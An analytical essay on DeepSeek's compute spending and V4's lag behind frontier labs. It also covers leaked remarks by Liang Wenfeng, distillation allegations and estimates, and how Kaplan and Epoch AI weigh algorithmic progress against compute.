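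The claim about total spending is weaker. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's 2023 spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million. SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek and High-Flyer works out to about $640 million a year, which would make their spending comparable to Anthropic's. But DeepSeek reportedly spent $170 million on infrastructure in 2025, which would be too little to be comparable, even allowing for the chips it already had.

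### How far V4 trails the leaders

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the counting rule, that took

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or three times as much as V3. At V3's efficiency, it would take 7.9 million H800 GPU-hours and cost about $16 million.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro came slightly behind the leading models. When it reasoned at maximum length, it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell just short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this, *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model trails the frontier by 3 to 6 months. V4-Pro did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with texts of up to a million tokens but worse on tests of knowledge. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came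 close to Opus 4.5.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and found that it lagged the frontier by about 8 months. CAISI combined results from a suite of benchmarks, while DeepSeek's estimate of 6 months concerns reasoning, where a model can partly make up for weaker knowledge by thinking longer. DeepSeek also has a product to promote, and CAISI belongs to a government that restricts chip sales to China. Given these differences, the two estimates are fairly close.

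DeepSeek's progress against its own earlier models is easier to interpret. V4-Flash took about a quarter less pre-training compute than V3, yet DeepSeek reports that it reasons about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro when it is allowed to reason for long enough. In 16 months, DeepSeek learned to get a far better model from a smaller pre-training run. Some of the improvement comes from compute used after pre-training, because V4-Flash had more post-training than V3 and generates much longer reasoning when it answers. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash's base model performs on a par with V4-Pro's, which suggests that the gains have continued since April.

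These comparisons cover only released models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 that scored 186.3 on the company's index of combined benchmarks, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. DeepSeek may have unreleased models too, but benchmarks of public models probably understate how far ahead the largest laboratories are.

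### What Liang reportedly told investors

In late July 2026, a record of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked onto the Chinese internet. DeepSeek has not authenticated it. According to The Low Down, a newsletter from the research firm Momentum Works that translated some of the answers, Liang has not confirmed the recording either.

According to the leaked record, Liang said DeepSeek was about two years behind the leading American companies and had about one-twentieth of their compute, and blamed every gap on this shortage. But Liang also told investors that exploratory research uses hardly any chips and that "what it needs is ideas". Liang compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can try, with no way to predict who will pull out something good.

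The two statements are compatible if exploring an idea takes much less compute than making it work in a leading model. DeepSeek's four innovations followed that pattern, and its working habits are consistent with it. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, researchers spend at most half their time on assigned tasks and can spend the rest on their own projects as long as compute is available.

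However, continual learning, Liang's example of research that needs few chips, has not yet produced a result. The aim is for a model to keep acquiring knowledge after its training ends. Liang said that DeepSeek had many promising ideas for this but had not made any of them work, and that nobody else had either. Coming up with ideas may take few chips, but it is unclear how many a solution will take.

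Liang attributed the gap in post-training mainly to high-quality labeled data, the examples and judgments that people prepare for training, which conflicts with the claim that compute explains every gap. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labeling. American companies had started earlier, but Liang expected Chinese developers to largely solve the problem within a year and did not expect money or chips to limit their pace. However, DeepSeek could not afford as much labeling as its American rivals, so part of its disadvantage was a general lack of money.

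Liang's audience also matters. A founder who is speaking to investors has a reason to blame weaknesses on something that more investment can fix.

### Spending and fundraising in 2026

DeepSeek's recent spending suggests that it does not regard ideas as a full substitute for chips. 凤凰网 reported that the company spent 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025, a nearly sixteenfold rise in the monthly average. Revenue in those seven months was about 475 million yuan, or 4 percent of the infrastructure spending.

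Some of the new chips will serve customers, and those DeepSeek bought outright will last for years, so the increase in research compute is probably smaller than the increase in spending. ChinaTalk writes that Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than the larger Chinese internet companies received. In the leaked record, Liang says that those companies need Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry.

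The money comes partly from DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. The Low Down reports that the company raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in May 2026, with Liang contributing 40 percent. That would cover about 32 months of infrastructure spending at the average rate of the first seven months of the year. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that DeepSeek paused a further funding round and postponed its plans to go public.

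These sums are still small by American standards. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Josh You's figures, which is more than DeepSeek's entire fundraising round. Anthropic's monthly spending was about 15 times DeepSeek's average for January to July. The periods differ, and the totals may count purchased and rented chips differently, but the ratio is close to the twentyfold gap Liang described.

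### What a lag is worth in compute

Amodei's trend makes it possible to convert a delay into an amount of compute. If the cost of a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, a laboratory that reaches it m months after the leader can do so with

4^(m/12)

times less compute. The table applies this to the three estimates of DeepSeek's lag.

| Estimate | Lag | Saving from arriving later |
|---|---|---|
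| DeepSeek, for V4-Pro's reasoning | 3–6 months | 1.4–2 times |
| CAISI, for V4-Pro overall | 8 months | 2.5 times |
| Liang, in the leaked record | 2 years | 16 times |

If Liang's figures are right, the delay accounts for almost all of the twentyfold difference in compute. DeepSeek would be doing about as well as an ordinary follower with one-twentieth of the compute, with little sign of unusual efficiency. If CAISI's figure for the delay is right and the difference in compute is still twentyfold, the delay accounts for a factor of only 2.5, and DeepSeek would have to make up the remaining factor of eight in some other way.

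The calculation is crude. Amodei's trend describes the cost of training a model, while Liang was apparently comparing the compute of whole companies, much of which goes to serving customers. DeepSeek has far fewer customers than OpenAI, so the difference in research compute may be smaller. The trend is also one executive's estimate, and if costs fall faster than he estimates, each month of delay would account for a larger difference in compute. Still, the table shows that a short lag is much better evidence of substitution than a long one, and estimates differ on whether DeepSeek's lag is short or long.

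### Methods that others published

DeepSeek could also make up for missing compute by using what other companies have already learned. Most of the innovations that Barnett lists for V3 came from outside DeepSeek.

V4 continued to combine outside work with DeepSeek's own. The Muon optimizer came from elsewhere, as did hyper-connections, a method that ByteDance researchers devised for passing information between layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a single vector for each token. Hyper-connections keep several vectors per token and let the model learn how to mix them:

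X′ = B X + C F(A X)

X holds the token's vectors before the layer, and X′ holds them after it. A combines the vectors into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the old vectors with one another.

DeepSeek found that stacking many such layers often made training unstable. The signal passes through a new B at each layer, so small amplifications multiply. If each of 60 layers enlarged it by 5 percent, it would end up 19 times as large. DeepSeek therefore allowed only matrices with no negative entries in which every row and column adds up to 1. Such a matrix takes weighted averages of the vectors, so it cannot amplify them. To produce one, the program makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

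This is an improvement, but DeepSeek did not have to discover that hyper-connections were worth improving. The same is true of its mixture-of-experts design, which improved on Google's, and of GRPO, which simplified OpenAI's PPO. DeepSeek's contributions were valuable, but other laboratories funded the exploration that preceded them.

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but the model showed that training for long reasoning could work, and several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had done it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. Part of that tenfold difference may reflect approaches DeepSeek did not have to try. Its attempts with smaller models had failed, and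 without o1's example it would have had less reason to expect a larger model to succeed.

Followers can move quickly even in difficult fields. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

### Distillation and the allegations against DeepSeek

Unlike a published method, distillation can transfer a strong model's abilities directly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had found signs that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models.

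During the peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They acknowledged that V3-Base had been trained on web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' models. The denial covers only R1 and reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, so it does not settle whether DeepSeek trained its models on Claude's answers, or trained other models on OpenAI's.

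It is easier to study how much distillation could have helped, because DeepSeek published its results from distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The scores are percentages on a mathematics competition, a collection of mathematics problems, and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
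| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest distilled model kept most of R1's ability on MATH, but performance on AIME and GPQA fell steadily as the models got smaller. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

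Epoch AI estimates that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, though the evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only one part of its recipe. Another example is GPT-5-mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. Human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time, but small models like GPT-5-mini do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

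Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what V3 used in pre-training, are enough to distill R1. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. That estimate doesn't cover DeepSeek, but it suggests that a company could gather more than enough data before anyone stopped it.

A company cannot build its whole program on distillation, because the owner of a strong model can restrict access to it or never release it. A developer that wants its model to reason in many settings also needs large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that it can do this itself.

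### Why efficiency may not close a tenfold gap

*Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that, even with all of these advantages, a laboratory probably could not compete with rivals that have ten times as much compute. Epoch AI published the essay on 7 April 2026, just before V4.

A laboratory's effective compute is the compute it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. If a new method makes every laboratory three times as efficient, one with a tenth of its rivals' compute still has a tenth of their effective compute. To catch up, it must become ten times as efficient as its rivals, but they can copy its methods. DeepSeek makes copying easy by publishing its designs.

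Epoch AI sees little reason to expect smaller laboratories to invent better methods faster. Smaller laboratories have an incentive to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a company planning a very large training run has more to lose from an unproven design. But richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some innovations, like the transformer, help most in the largest models. Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important advances, including the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

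Laboratories with a lot of compute also had most of the field's researchers, so this history is weaker evidence for the importance of compute than it looks. DeepSeek's own list of innovations is impressive for a laboratory of its size. Other companies have adopted MLA and GRPO, though, so DeepSeek's lead from those methods did not last.

Copying helps a smaller laboratory more, but it takes time. Even if a company learned exactly how a new model worked the day it was released, it might need three months to train its own, while the leader continued to make progress. Copying also doesn't seem to eliminate research costs, judging by how much MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend on experiments.

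That leaves distillation as the follower's main advantage. If it is worth a factor of three to six in effective compute, it reduces a tenfold gap to between 1.7 and 3.3. Under Amodei's trend, a laboratory with that much less effective compute would trail by 4 to 10 months. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of V4-Pro's lag, 3 to 8 months, fall mostly within that range. Heavy distillation could therefore explain DeepSeek's position without any lasting lead in algorithms. With a twentyfold gap, the expected lag would be 10 to 16 months, and DeepSeek would need better methods of its own to explain why the estimated lag is shorter. Nobody outside the company knows how much it distilled from others, so outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart.

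Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough that would let a smaller laboratory catch up. It also notes that Chinese models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind American ones, and suggests this is because the difference in compute has not changed much either. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said, however, that the gap between the two countries may be widening.

### Kaplan's account of algorithms and compute

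*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a later article from Anthropic, seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote it in response to similar data from OpenAI, and it includes the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. The article argues that most recent gains in ability have come from algorithmic progress, so total training compute has become a poor guide to how capable a model is.

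Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Most of these models therefore used at most about ten times as much training compute as V4-Pro, even though Anthropic's figure includes post-training and DeepSeek's does not.

The statement may not cover Anthropic's strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), points out that it concerns "most" of the year's models. The largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute, and Nesov roughly guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. If so, Fable 5 used about thirty times as much compute as V4-Pro.

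Other data in Kaplan's article show that a model can improve a great deal without better pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pre-training loss, 0.279, according to 机器之心, but their scores on Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, the stage for which DeepSeek developed GRPO. A laboratory that lacks the compute for the largest pre-training run can still improve its models through reinforcement learning, but it needs compute to generate and score answers during training.

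Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier with no single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, as AI research becomes more productive. At V3's efficiency, a run of that size would take 81 million H800 GPU-hours and cost about $160 million. DeepSeek could afford that, since it reportedly spent ten times as much on infrastructure in seven months. The 20,000 H100 equivalents that Liang reportedly described could finish the run in about five and a half months if they were used for nothing else.

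If runs of that size are enough, a company like DeepSeek is behind mainly because of the cost of learning what to put into them. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending fits this view. The $160 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, although some of that spending went to serving customers.

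Kaplan and Epoch AI therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Kaplan describes why models have improved over time, while Epoch AI asks why one company stays ahead of another at a given moment. Better algorithms can improve models across the field even if compute largely determines who finds those algorithms first. Kaplan's loss curves do not prove this, because they show how much each model improved but not how much compute it used. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it has urged legislators since June 2026 to lower the compute threshold for safety rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and evidence that frontier models need less compute supports that proposal.

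Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research compute and labor combine:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The exponents come from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and are assumptions more than measurements. Under this formula, a laboratory with the same researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute would progress 35 percent as fast and need 6.6 times as much research labor to keep up. With a twentieth of the compute, it would progress 26 percent as fast and need nearly 12 times as much labor.

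At those speeds, a laboratory that relied only on its own research would fall further behind every year. Chinese models have instead trailed by a fairly steady margin, which suggests that their developers gain a lot from work done elsewhere, choose experiments unusually well, or both.

AI systems can supply some of the missing labor. Liang reportedly told investors that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help the company develop the one after it. But DeepSeek's competitors have stronger models and more chips to run them on. Adjusting for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, Tadepalli calculates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration in the company's research. If laboratories increasingly use AI to do research, a shortage of chips would limit both how many experiments they can run and how many AI systems they can use for research.
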